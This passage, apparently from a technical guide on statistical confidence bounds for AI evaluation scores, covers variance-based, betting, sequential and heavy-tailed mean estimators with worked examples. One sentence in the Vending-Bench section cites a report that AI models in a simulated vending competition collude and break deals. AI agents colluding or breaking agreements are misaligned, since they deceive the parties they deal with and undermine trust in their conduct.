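|---|---|
| Range formula | 0.73 |
| Bernstein, simpler form | 0.031 |
| Bennett | 0.017 |
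| Bentkus | 0.0053 |
| True probability | 0.0034 |

For ordinary 95% intervals the improvement is smaller. With many scores, Bentkus's half-width approaches 2.43σ/√n, compared with 2.72σ/√n for Bernstein and Bennett, so his bound gives the same width with about 20% fewer scores.

Kuchibhotla and Zheng simulated 0/1 scores with a mean of 0.25 and gave each method the true variance. The bounds were set to fail at most 5% of the time. On average, Hoeffding's failed 0.2% of the time, Bernstein's 0.6% and Bentkus's 1.4%, so even Bentkus's was conservative. Bentkus's bound has no simple formula, but Kuchibhotla and Zheng provide a fast algorithm for it.

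### Where a variance bound can come from

The variance limit must hold for the whole population of scores. An evaluator who instead uses the variance of the sampled scores needs a wider interval, which the next section covers.

A comparison between two models is one good source of a variance bound. If the models answer differently on at most a share d of questions, the mean squared difference between their scores is at most d, and so is the variance of the difference. Bennett's inequality also holds with the mean square in place of the variance, and R can then be 1, the largest possible size of a difference, instead of the range of 2.

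In the earlier comparison on 1,000 questions, the range formula gave a difference in accuracy of 0.01 ± 0.086. If the evaluator knew that the models answer differently on at most 3% of questions, Bernstein's half-width would be 0.016.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses this argument to test each new version of a model against the old one. Testing 32 versions with an error of at most 0.01 and 99.99% reliability requires about 267,000 labelled examples under the range formula, but about 29,000 under Bennett's inequality if each new version changes at most 10% of the predictions.

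The system can check this limit without labels by comparing the two models' predictions. It then needs labels only for the examples where the predictions differ, about 2,200 for a single comparison. If it estimates the disagreement from a sample, it uses an upper limit for d and reserves half of the error probability for the chance that this upper limit is too low.

If we know that nonzero scores are rare, we can also bound the variance. Suppose a company knows from its records that a model uses a payment tool in at most 1% of conversations. Graders score the harm in those conversations from 0 to 1, and all other conversations score 0. The mean harm is then at most 0.01, and the variance is at most 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

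But we already know from the records that the mean is between 0 and 0.01, so a half-width of 0.0098 from 1,000 conversations adds little. The variance bound becomes useful with 100,000 conversations, where it gives a half-width of 0.0009, compared with 0.0043 from the range formula.

Earlier scores can supply a limit too, if the evaluator allows for the error in estimating it. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved that m earlier scores with sample standard deviation S give the following limit with probability at least 1 − δ′:

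σ ≤ S + R √( 2 ln(1/δ′) / (m − 1) )

Bounding the variance from earlier scores can take a lot of data. With δ′ = 0.01 and scores between 0 and 1, even 1,000 identical earlier scores only show that σ is at most 0.096. If S is 0.05, the evaluator needs 3,686 earlier scores to establish that the variance is at most 0.01, nearly four times the 984 in the opening example. Collecting that many makes sense if the evaluator can reuse the limit for many later averages.

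To keep the total error probability for one such average at 5%, the evaluator can allow only 4% for the average itself. With 1,000 new scores, this increases the half-width from 0.0098 to 0.0101.

*Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) gives a tighter limit on the variance. Maurer and Pontil's proof uses a cautious limit on how much the sample variance can vary, whereas the newer method estimates that variability from the data. In large samples of roughly bell-shaped scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the older method's margin of error for the variance is about 14 times as large as the newer method's.

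Whichever method the evaluator uses, the earlier scores must come from the same population as the new ones. A variance limit established for one model may be too low for its successor, and a new grader or harder questions can also increase the variance.

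## What if the variance has to be estimated from the same scores?

An evaluator often has only the scores from which to estimate the variance. Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, warn that replacing σ² with the sample variance, S², in Bernstein's formula does not always give a valid interval.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and the evaluator scores 100 answers. If none of them is harmful, which happens 13% of the time, S is zero and only the second term of Bernstein's half-width remains. At 95% confidence that term is 0.012, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.012 and misses the true rate of 0.02. If the true rate is 1.3%, the interval misses it at least 27% of the time. Collecting more scores does not fix this, because the second term shrinks as n grows. With 10,000 scores,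 the interval misses a rate of 1.3 in 10,000 just as often.

### An upper limit on the unknown standard deviation

An empirical Bernstein bound widens the interval enough to allow for the error in S. The best-known version comes from Maurer and Pontil's 2009 paper. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ:

μ ≤ average + √( 2S² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

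The same margin applies below the average. A two-sided interval uses δ/2 on each side, which changes ln(2/δ) to ln(4/δ). For scores with range R, the last term is R times as large.

The proof starts with an upper limit on σ. Seldin sets a simple version of this limit as an exercise. Half the squared difference between two independent scores has mean σ² and lies between 0 and ½, so an evaluator can split the scores into pairs, compute this quantity for each pair, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the results. But the margin of error for σ² then shrinks only like 1/√n, even if σ is zero. When σ is tiny, the margin for σ shrinks only like 1/n^(1/4).

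Maurer and Pontil get a better limit by showing that S² varies less when σ is small. Changing one score can lower nS² by at most 1. If we take the largest possible reduction for each score, the squares of these reductions add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nS². A known inequality for quantities with these two properties gives:

P(σ² − S² ≥ s) ≤ exp( −(n − 1)s² / (2σ²) )

Setting the right side equal to δ′ and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ′:

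σ² − 2cσ ≤ S², where c = √( ln(1/δ′) / (2(n − 1)) )

Adding c² to both sides completes the square, so σ is at most c + √(S² + c²). This bound is at most S + 2c, the limit used for earlier scores in the previous section.

The other ingredient is Bennett's inequality, in the form that has the same two terms as Bernstein's half-width. Allow an error probability of δ/2 for the limit on σ and δ/2 for Bennett's inequality. By the union bound, which adds the two error probabilities, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Writing L for ln(2/δ) and replacing σ with its upper limit gives a margin of:

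S√(2L/n) + √(2L/(n − 1)) · √(2L/n) + L/(3n)

The middle term is at most 2L/(n − 1) and the last is at most L/(3(n − 1)). Together they are at most 7L/(3(n − 1)), six-sevenths of which comes from not knowing σ. This completes the proof.

### When Hoeffding's interval is shorter

With 100 scores between 0 and 1 and a sample variance of 0.01, Maurer and Pontil's bound has a half-width of 0.133 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.136, so estimating the variance barely narrows the interval. With 1,000 scores and the same sample variance, Maurer and Pontil's half-width is 0.020 and Hoeffding's is 0.043. An evaluator who knew in advance that the variance was at most 0.01 would get 0.0098 from Bernstein's inequality with 1,000 scores.

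The table shows how many scores it takes before Maurer and Pontil's interval becomes shorter than Hoeffding's.

| Sample variance | Scores needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 (identical scores) | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95 |
| 0.09 | 476 |
| 0.16 | 3,458 |
| 0.2016 (0/1 scores, 72% correct) | about 125,000 |
| 0.25 | never |

In large samples the second term hardly matters, but the first contains ln(4/δ) where Hoeffding's formula has ln(2/δ). Shekhar and Ramdas calculate that the bound can therefore be tighter than Hoeffding's at 95% confidence only if σ is below about 0.458. With 0/1 scores, σ is too high for this in any model with an accuracy between about 30% and 70%.

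Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas note that dividing the error probability δ better avoids part of this loss and makes the leading term match Bernstein's. The limit on σ can be given a small share of δ, because reducing its share mainly increases the term that shrinks like 1/n. A two-sided interval also uses this limit only once. With 100,000 scores and a sample variance of 0.01, allowing an error probability of 0.5% for the limit on σ and 4.5% for the average reduces the half-width from 0.00104 to 0.00097.

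### Betting against each candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas take advantage of low variance without first proving a limit on it. Their method tests each candidate mean m between 0 and 1 with an imaginary betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each score, choose a bet λ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. The choice can depend on earlier scores but not on the coming one.
3. After seeing the score X, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(X − m).
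4. Reject m if the wealth reaches 1/δ.

The candidates that are not rejected form the confidence interval. A positive λ is a bet that the scores will tend to exceed m, and a negative λ is a bet that they will tend to fall below it. The limits on λ keep the wealth from becoming negative.

If m is the true mean, X − m has mean zero, so the multiplier has mean 1 and the expected wealth stays at 1 however the evaluator bets. By Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. To see why, suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. The expected wealth is still 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it has reached 1/δ is at most δ. The method therefore rejects the true mean with probability at most δ. If m is not the true mean, good bets tend to make the wealth grow, and the evaluator eventually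 rejects m.

Suppose ten scores all equal 0.85, and the evaluator chose λ = 1 in advance. Each score multiplies the wealth against the candidate 0.5 by 1.35, so the wealth after ten scores is 1.35¹⁰, or 20.1. This exceeds 1/0.05 = 20, so the evaluator can reject 0.5 with a one-sided error probability of 5%. Lower candidates give even larger wealth, so the evaluator can reject them too. Hoeffding's lower limit for the same scores is 0.46, and Maurer and Pontil's is below zero.

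Hoeffding's bound corresponds to a less favourable game, in which each score multiplies the bettor's wealth by exp(λ(X − m) − λ²/8). By Hoeffding's lemma, this multiplier has a mean of at most 1 when m is the true mean. The mean is usually below 1, so the bettor usually loses money on average. In the example, Hoeffding's best λ is 1.55, and ten scores raise the wealth to only 11, compared with 76 in the fair game with the same λ.

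### Choosing the bets

Larger bets do not always work better. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 questions right and the evaluator tests the candidate m = 0.6 with the same bet on every question.

| Bet λ | Multiplier for a right answer | Multiplier for a wrong answer | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The best constant bet here is 0.5, and doubling it turns a large gain into a loss. For 0/1 scores, the best constant bet in hindsight gives a final wealth of exp(n · KL(average ‖ m)), the quantity used in the KL bound, but a real bettor has to choose a bet without knowing the average.

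Approximating ln(1 + x) as x − x²/2 gives a good bet. Let D be the sum of the differences X − m and Q the sum of their squares. With a constant bet λ, the logarithm of the final wealth is then roughly λD − λ²Q/2. Its maximum is λ²Q/2, reached at λ = D/Q. When the evaluator can only just reject the candidate m, this maximum equals ln(1/δ), so the bet should be √(2 ln(1/δ)/Q). If m is close to the true mean, Q is about nσ².

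Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore recommend the following bet for a planned number of scores n:

λ = √( 2 ln(2/δ) / (n × estimated variance) )

The evaluator updates the variance estimate after each score, starting from ¼, and caps the bet at half or three-quarters of the largest bet allowed. When scores vary little, the bets grow and the interval becomes narrower. A poor estimate leads to poor bets and a wider interval, but the game at the true mean remains fair, so the coverage is still at least 1 − δ.

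The logarithm is ln(2/δ) because the recommended "hedged" method splits the initial wealth in half. The evaluator bets one half on the mean being above m and the other on it being below, and rejects m if either half grows to 1/δ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas proved that the surviving candidates then form a single interval, whereas some other betting strategies can leave gaps.

A betting interval, unlike a sample variance, depends on the order of the scores, so the evaluator should fix the order before seeing any of them. Averaging the final wealth over many random orders is also valid if the scores are independent, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that a similar procedure made little difference to their empirical Bernstein interval.

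That empirical Bernstein interval replaces the multiplier 1 + λ(X − m) with an exponential, which makes it possible to write the interval as a formula:

( ΣλᵢXᵢ ± [ ln(2/δ) + Σ(Xᵢ − Mᵢ)² (−ln(1 − λᵢ) − λᵢ) ] ) / Σλᵢ

Here Mᵢ is an estimate of the mean from the scores before Xᵢ, and each λᵢ is between 0 and 1. The game is no longer exactly fair, but the evaluator doesn't need a separate limit on σ. Seldin covers a related "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which uses the average of the squared scores. The best λ for this inequality depends on those same scores, so the evaluator tries several values fixed in advance and divides the error probability among them.

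### How wide the intervals are

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas simulated 0/1 scores with high and low variance, and continuous scores that were evenly spread or concentrated. In all four cases, the hedged interval was generally narrower than the empirical Bernstein intervals, including their own. It was also narrower than the intervals from Bentkus's bound and an older bound by Theodore Anderson. Each comparison averaged only five random samples. Computing hedged intervals for the first 1,000 scores, with 1,000 candidate means, took 0.25 seconds on a laptop. The slowest of the seven betting strategies they timed took 197 seconds.

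Jain and colleagues tested the methods on a different problem, estimating integrals of functions with values between 0 and 1. Each score was the function's average over a small set of evenly spread random points. They varied the function, its number of inputs, the total number of points and the size of each set, and ran each combination 20 times, for 11,200 comparisons. The hedged interval was narrower than Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's empirical Bernstein interval about 92.1% of the time. But intervals based on the central limit theorem, which have no finite-sample guarantee, were narrower than the hedged ones 99.6% of the time.

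For large samples of scores between 0 and 1, the half-width at 95% confidence is approximately the number in the next table divided by √n.

| Method | Half-width × √n | Needs a known variance? | Finite-sample guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.36 | No | Yes |
| Maurer and Pontil | 2.96σ | No | Yes |
| Bernstein | 2.72σ | Yes | Yes |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, empirical Bernstein | 2.72σ | No | Yes |
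| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, hedged betting | 2.72σ | No | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 1.96σ | No | No |

With enough scores, a betting interval is about as short as if the evaluator had known the variance. Shekhar and Ramdas also asked how short any valid interval could be for a given sample size. Suppose the true distribution of scores has mean μ, and another distribution between 0 and 1 has mean m. If samples from the two are too similar to tell apart, a method whose intervals cover m under the second distribution must usually include m under the first as well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions measures how easy they are to distinguish. For each m, the hardest distribution to distinguish from the true one is the distribution with mean m that has the smallest divergence from it.

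Shekhar and Ramdas proved that, when δ is small, any valid interval must usually extend to means whose smallest divergence is about ln(1/δ)/n. They also proved an upper limit on the width of a betting interval in terms of the same divergence. The upper limit differs from the lower one only by an extra factor of 2 and a term, added to ln(1/δ), that grows like ln n. They knew of no comparable result for the older methods.

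These results can still be improved at ordinary confidence levels. In large samples, Gaffke's interval, described earlier, has the same guarantee but a half-width close to 1.96σ/√n.

### Bets that adjust to the remaining scores

Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, improve the betting method for a fixed number of scores. They start from the fact that the evaluator only needs to reach a wealth of 1/δ, and more is useless. If the final wealth is always either 0 or 1/δ, then because its mean is 1, the method rejects the true mean with probability exactly δ. A final wealth between these two values leaves part of the allowed error unused.

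STaR stands for "sequential target-recalculating". Before each score, the method works out how much the wealth still has to grow and how many scores remain. Applied to Hoeffding's game, with current wealth W and k scores remaining, the bet is:

λ = √( 8 ln(1/(δW)) / k )

With 100 scores and δ = 0.05, the first bet is 0.49, and the betting stops once the wealth reaches 20. If the wealth is 10 after 50 scores, it only has to double, so the next bet is 0.33. If the wealth is ½ at that point, it has to grow 40-fold, so the next bet is 0.77. Voráček and Orabona proved that this version of Hoeffding's test rejects every candidate that the ordinary version rejects, and sometimes more. They proved the same for a simplified version of Bernstein's test.

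STaR-Bets applies the idea to the fair game, using a running estimate of the mean of (X − m)². In experiments with 1,000 repetitions, its lower confidence limits were closer to the true mean than those of the hedged method. For most distributions, its coverage did not differ significantly from the intended level, while the hedged method's coverage was usually close to 100%.

For 0/1 scores, STaR-Bets often beat the Clopper–Pearson interval when samples were small, and it stayed close to a randomised version of Clopper–Pearson that the authors describe as optimal. For continuous scores from Beta distributions, STaR-Bets usually gave a tighter lower limit than Student's t when the mean was below 0.5. Student's t gave the tighter limit when the mean was above 0.5, but it covered the true mean less often than its stated confidence level. Scores from a strong model with a few bad failures are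 skewed in the same way as the Beta scores with means above 0.5. As samples grew to 500 scores, the two methods' results became nearly identical.

Part of the advantage over Clopper–Pearson may come from randomness added at the end. The method draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects m if the final wealth is at least U/δ. This keeps the guarantee, because a final wealth of W leads to rejection with probability at most δW, and the mean of W is at most 1. But two evaluators with the same scores in the same order can report different intervals. Voráček and Orabona found that the randomness usually had a small effect, except with small samples, small variances and means near 1. These are common when strong models take short tests.

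They also analysed a version that does not recalculate its target, and proved that its lower limit is at most about σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n) below the average in large samples, without the extra ln n from Shekhar and Ramdas's analysis. They call this width optimal, although at δ = 0.05 it is 2.45σ/√n, compared with 1.64σ/√n for an exact lower limit with Gaussian scores. The ratio of the two widths approaches 1 only as δ becomes very small. The proof does not cover STaR-Bets, so the evidence that STaR-Bets nearly matches Student's t is experimental. They leave open how much recalculating the target helps in theory.

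### Bounds that use the whole sample

Anderson's 1969 bound uses the share of scores at or below each value x, instead of a variance estimate or bets. If the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is within Hoeffding's half-width, ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), of the true probability for all x at once.

For the lower limit, the evaluator finds the lowest mean consistent with this by moving the highest-scoring share ε of the sample down to 0. For the upper limit, the evaluator moves the lowest-scoring share ε up to 1. If every moved score travelled the full distance between 0 and 1, the result would be Hoeffding's interval.

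With 100 scores that all equal 0.85, ε is 0.136 at 95% confidence. The lower limit is 0.85 × (1 − 0.136) = 0.735, and the upper limit is 0.85 + 0.136 × 0.15 = 0.870. Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.714 to 0.986, which is twice as wide. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) notes that Anderson's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's for any sample. But its width shrinks only like 1/√n even when all scores are identical, so the bounds that adapt to the variance eventually become tighter.

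Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller tightened Anderson's bound further in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. Their method needs computer simulation and, according to Voráček and Orabona, does not scale well to large samples. It is mainly useful for samples of about 10 to 50 scores, and it was the best available method for those sizes when it appeared in 2021. Voráček and Orabona report that STaR-Bets gives shorter intervals even for samples that small.

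### Stopping early

Grading can be expensive, so an evaluator may want to check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. The coverage guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval does not hold under this procedure. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with known σ, and the evaluator computes the usual 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points. Each interval misses the true mean 5% of the time, but at least one of the ten misses it about 19% of the time. An evaluator who stops as soon as the interval excludes some target may stop on one of these misses.

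A confidence sequence solves this problem. It consists of one interval for every sample size, and the probability that all of them contain the true mean is at least 1 − δ. The evaluator can then stop at any time and for any reason, including the scores so far, and can report the intersection of the intervals up to that point.

Betting produces a confidence sequence automatically, because Ville's inequality applies to the wealth at all times at once. In the example with scores of 0.85, an evaluator who only wanted to know whether the mean exceeds 0.5 could have stopped at the tenth score without planning to in advance.

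Hoeffding's game shows what this flexibility costs. If the evaluator uses the same λ for every score, the half-width after t scores is:

ε = ( ln(2/δ) + tλ²/8 ) / (tλ)

Choosing λ = √(8 ln(2/δ)/n) makes this equal to the ordinary Hoeffding half-width at t = n. The table shows both half-widths at 95% confidence, with λ chosen for n = 1,000.

| Scores so far | Ordinary Hoeffding half-width | Confidence sequence |
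|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| 250 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 4,000 | 0.021 | 0.027 |

An evaluator who plans to collect 1,000 scores can therefore check the interval after every score, and at 1,000 it will be no wider than an ordinary interval. If the evaluator stops at a quarter of the planned number, or continues to four times the planned number, the interval will be 25% wider than an ordinary one for the same number of scores.

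With a constant λ, the half-width never falls below λ/8, which is 0.021 here. For an evaluation with no planned end, the bets have to shrink over time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend replacing n in their formula with t ln(t + 1), where t counts the scores. The width then shrinks roughly like √(ln t / t) instead of 1/√t. More elaborate strategies achieve √(ln ln t / t) but can give wider intervals at practical sample sizes.

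STaR-Bets is less suitable for open-ended evaluations because it needs to know how many scores remain. If it is behind near the end, it bets aggressively, which can leave almost no wealth for testing further scores.

Betting intervals remain valid if each new score has mean μ given all the earlier ones, even if the scores are not independent or their spread changes over time. Several questions about the same passage can violate this condition on the mean.

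Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapted the method to a fixed benchmark from which the evaluator draws questions without repeats. Here, a candidate mean for the whole benchmark and the scores so far together determine what the remaining questions must average. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the first 5,000 average 0.6, an overall mean of 0.5 would require the remaining questions to average 0.4, so the next bet is against 0.4 instead of 0.5. In their simulations, this method gave narrower intervals than the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein methods for sampling without repeats.

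## What if the variance is bounded but the range is not?

Some evaluations have no highest possible score. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the final balance in dollars, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a version with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A later model could earn far more. Results can also differ widely between runs of one model. The developers of the original Vending-Bench, quoted in The Decoder, found that every model had some runs that "derail".

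Completion times have no upper bound unless the evaluator sets a time limit. Log loss also has no upper bound. It equals −ln p when a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 13.8 for one in a million.

The intervals of Hoeffding, Bernstein, and Maurer and Pontil all need a known range. Suppose the evaluator knows only that the variance is at most σ².

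### Chebyshev's inequality

The squared error of an average of n independent scores has a mean of at most σ²/n. Applying Markov's inequality to this squared error gives Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ gives the half-width:

ε = σ / √(nδ)

With five runs at 95% confidence, this equals 2σ. If the standard deviation of a model's final balance is at most $3,000, the half-width is $6,000, more than half of the highest average balance above.

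Chebyshev's inequality also works for bounded scores, whose standard deviation is at most R/2. For 100 scores of 0 or 1, it gives a half-width of 0.224, compared with 0.136 from Hoeffding's inequality. The teaching notes *Confidence bounds via the Chebychev and Hoeffding Inequalities* describe Hoeffding's bound as exponentially better.

The difference comes from how the two half-widths depend on δ. If the scores had σ² as a variance proxy, the half-width would be σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). At δ = 0.05, this is 2.7 standard errors (multiples of σ/√n), compared with 4.5 for Chebyshev. At δ = 0.001, it is 3.9, compared with 31.6, so Chebyshev's interval needs about 66 times as many scores to reach the same width. Error probabilities this small arise in ordinary work, for example when an evaluator wants 50 intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence and so can allow each one an error probability of only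 0.001.

### Why the plain average cannot do much better

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that Chebyshev's inequality is nearly the best possible bound for the plain average if the evaluator knows only the variance. The proof uses a three-valued distribution in which most scores equal the mean and a few lie very far above or below it.

For example, suppose that one score in 100,000 is 316σ from the mean, equally likely to be above or below it, and that all the other scores equal the mean. The variance is 316²σ²/100,000, or about σ². A sample of 100 contains one of the extreme scores about 0.1% of the time. When it does, that score moves the average by 3.16σ, which is 31.6 standard errors. Chebyshev's half-width at δ = 0.001 is therefore about as short as it can be.

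The worst distribution depends on the sample size. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the average becomes nearly Gaussian as the sample grows. Catoni suggests this is one reason the weakness went unnoticed for so long.

The average can also do poorly on less contrived distributions. In one of Catoni's simulations, 90% of scores came from two narrow Gaussians and 10% from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30. With samples of 100 scores, Catoni's alternative estimator had smaller errors than the average at every probability level. With 1,000 scores, their errors were close.

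### Median-of-means

A different estimate of the mean can restore the logarithm. The simplest is median-of-means, which several groups of researchers proposed independently in the 1980s and 1990s:

1. Choose the number of blocks, k = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up.
2. Divide the n scores into k blocks of equal size m, without looking at their values.
3. Average the scores in each block.
4. Report the median of the k block averages.

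Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average is more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that far away only if at least half of the block averages are. Score each block 1 if its average is that far away and 0 otherwise. These are independent 0/1 scores with a mean of at most 1/4, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that they average 1/2 or more:

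exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8) ≤ δ

The half-width is 2σ/√m, which is about σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

As a small example, take these completion times in minutes, in five blocks of three.

| Block | Times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7, 5, 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 240, 3 | 83 |
| 5 | 8, 6, 7 | 7 |

The plain average is 21 minutes and the median-of-means is 6, but the smaller number is not necessarily more accurate. If one run in 15 really does take four hours, the true mean is about 21 minutes and the standard deviation is about 59 minutes. The median-of-means is then about 15 minutes too low, which is well within the error bound 2σ/√m of 68 minutes. Five blocks are also too few for a useful guarantee, since the bound on the probability of a larger error is exp(−5/8), or 0.54.

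At 95% confidence, the method needs 24 blocks and its half-width is 9.8 standard errors, more than twice Chebyshev's. Its interval is shorter than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 0.006. At δ = 0.001, its half-width is 15.0 standard errors. Using exact binomial probabilities and a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality reduces this to about 9.4 with 15 blocks.

Median-of-means still works if the variance is infinite but the mean of |X − μ|^1.5, for example, has a known upper bound. The half-width then shrinks only like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many scores.

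### Catoni's estimator

The plain average is the number y that makes the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the y that solves a similar equation:

Σ ψ(α(Xᵢ − y)) = 0

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −ln(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary scores count almost as much as they do in the average. Far from zero, ψ grows only like a logarithm, so an extreme score has much less influence than it does in the average. For example, ψ(100) is about 8.5.

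The logarithm also makes Chernoff's method work without a moment generating function for the scores, which may not exist. For every x, exp(ψ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2, and the mean of this expression depends only on the mean and variance of the scores. The left side of the equation falls as y rises, so the estimate can exceed μ + ε only if the sum at y = μ + ε is still zero or more. Markov's inequality then gives:

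P(estimate ≥ μ + ε) ≤ [1 − αε + α²(σ² + ε²)/2]ⁿ

The best choice is α = ε/(σ² + ε²), which makes the right side at most exp(−nε²/(2(σ² + ε²))). The same bound holds below the mean. Setting each equal to δ/2 gives the half-width:

ε = σ √( 2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 2 ln(2/δ)) )

With 100 scores, this half-width is 2.8 standard errors at δ = 0.05 and 4.2 at δ = 0.001. As the number of scores grows, it approaches the sub-Gaussian half-width.

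The evaluator has to choose δ and a limit on the variance before computing the estimate, because both affect α. If the limit is higher than the true variance, the interval is valid but wider than necessary. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) uses the estimator to choose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards, given a single limit on the options' variances. The formula also requires n to exceed 2 ln(2/δ), which means at least eight scores at 95% confidence, so five runs of a simulated business are too few.

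For the 15 completion times, if σ is at most 60 minutes, Catoni's estimate is 18.4 minutes, with a half-width of 59 minutes. Chebyshev's inequality gives a half-width of 69 minutes around the average of 21 minutes.

The table compares the guaranteed half-widths, measured in standard errors. It includes a trimmed mean that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, which uses half of the scores to set cut-offs, clips the other half at those cut-offs, and averages the clipped scores.

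| Method | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (Chebyshev) | 4.5 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Median-of-means | 9.8 | 15.0 | 21.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 28.7 | 38.2 | 50.7 |
| Catoni, large samples | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

Actual errors are often much smaller than these proved limits. For scores with a finite third moment, Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result showing that the standard deviation of median-of-means approaches 1.25σ/√n if the number of blocks grows slowly enough.

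Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator both give a different estimate for each δ. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this is unavoidable if an evaluator assumes only a finite variance, because no single estimate can then have an error proportional to σ√(ln(2/δ)/n) at widely different values of δ.

### The best possible constant

Catoni's estimator needs a limit on the variance even to produce an estimate. Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, removed this requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of their estimator is at most:

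σ (1 + o(1)) √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n )

The o(1) term vanishes as δ and ln(1/δ)/n both approach zero. No estimator can improve on the constant 2, even for Gaussian scores.

The method starts from a median-of-means estimate, κ, and discards a fraction of each score's deviation from κ. The fraction is proportional to the square of the deviation, up to a maximum of 100%. The fractions add up to ⅓ ln(1/δ), which is almost exactly one score at δ = 0.05. The method then averages what remains of the deviations and adds the result to κ. For the 15 completion times, it discards 99.8% of the four-hour run's deviation and gives an estimate of 5.4 minutes.

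Lee and Valiant's estimate is nearly as accurate as possible, but their result does not give the evaluator an interval because the error limit depends on the unknown σ.

van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, found the best exponential rate for a known variance limit. They fixed an error margin ε and asked how fast the probability of a larger error can shrink as n grows. For an estimator similar to Catoni's, but with two tuning parameters instead of one, they proved that:

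P(estimate > μ + ε) ≤ (1 + ε²/σ²)^(−n/2)

The same limit applies below the mean. In the worst case, no estimator's error probability can shrink at a faster exponential rate. Setting each limit to δ/2 gives a half-width of σ√((2/δ)^(2/n) − 1). With 100 scores at 95% confidence, this is 2.77 standard errors, slightly less than Catoni's 2.82. The gain is larger in small samples. For the 15 completion times, the half-width falls from 59 minutes to 48. With only five runs, the formula still gives a half-width of 1.84σ, compared with 2σ from Chebyshev's inequality.

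### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

The Bahadur–Savage theorem, introduced earlier, rules out useful intervals with guaranteed coverage when the evaluator knows neither a range nor a limit on the variance. Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved it in 1956. Jain and colleagues list the theorem's three conditions on the set of distributions that the evaluator considers possible:

- Every distribution in the set has a finite mean.
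- Every number is the mean of some distribution in the set.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

An interval with guaranteed coverage of 1 − δ over such a set must contain any given number m, not just the true mean μ, with probability at least 1 − δ. We can create a second distribution by replacing each score, with a small probability τ, by μ + (m − μ)/τ. This moves the mean from μ to m. A sample of n scores contains no replacements with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as τ approaches zero, and a sample without replacements is distributed exactly like one from the original distribution. The interval must contain m with probability at least 1 − δ under the second distribution, because m is its mean. It must therefore contain m almost as often under the original distribution, and the difference vanishes as τ approaches zero.

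Knowing that the variance is finite does not help, because if the original distribution has a finite variance, so does the second. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, stress this difference between estimating a mean and stating the error of the estimate.

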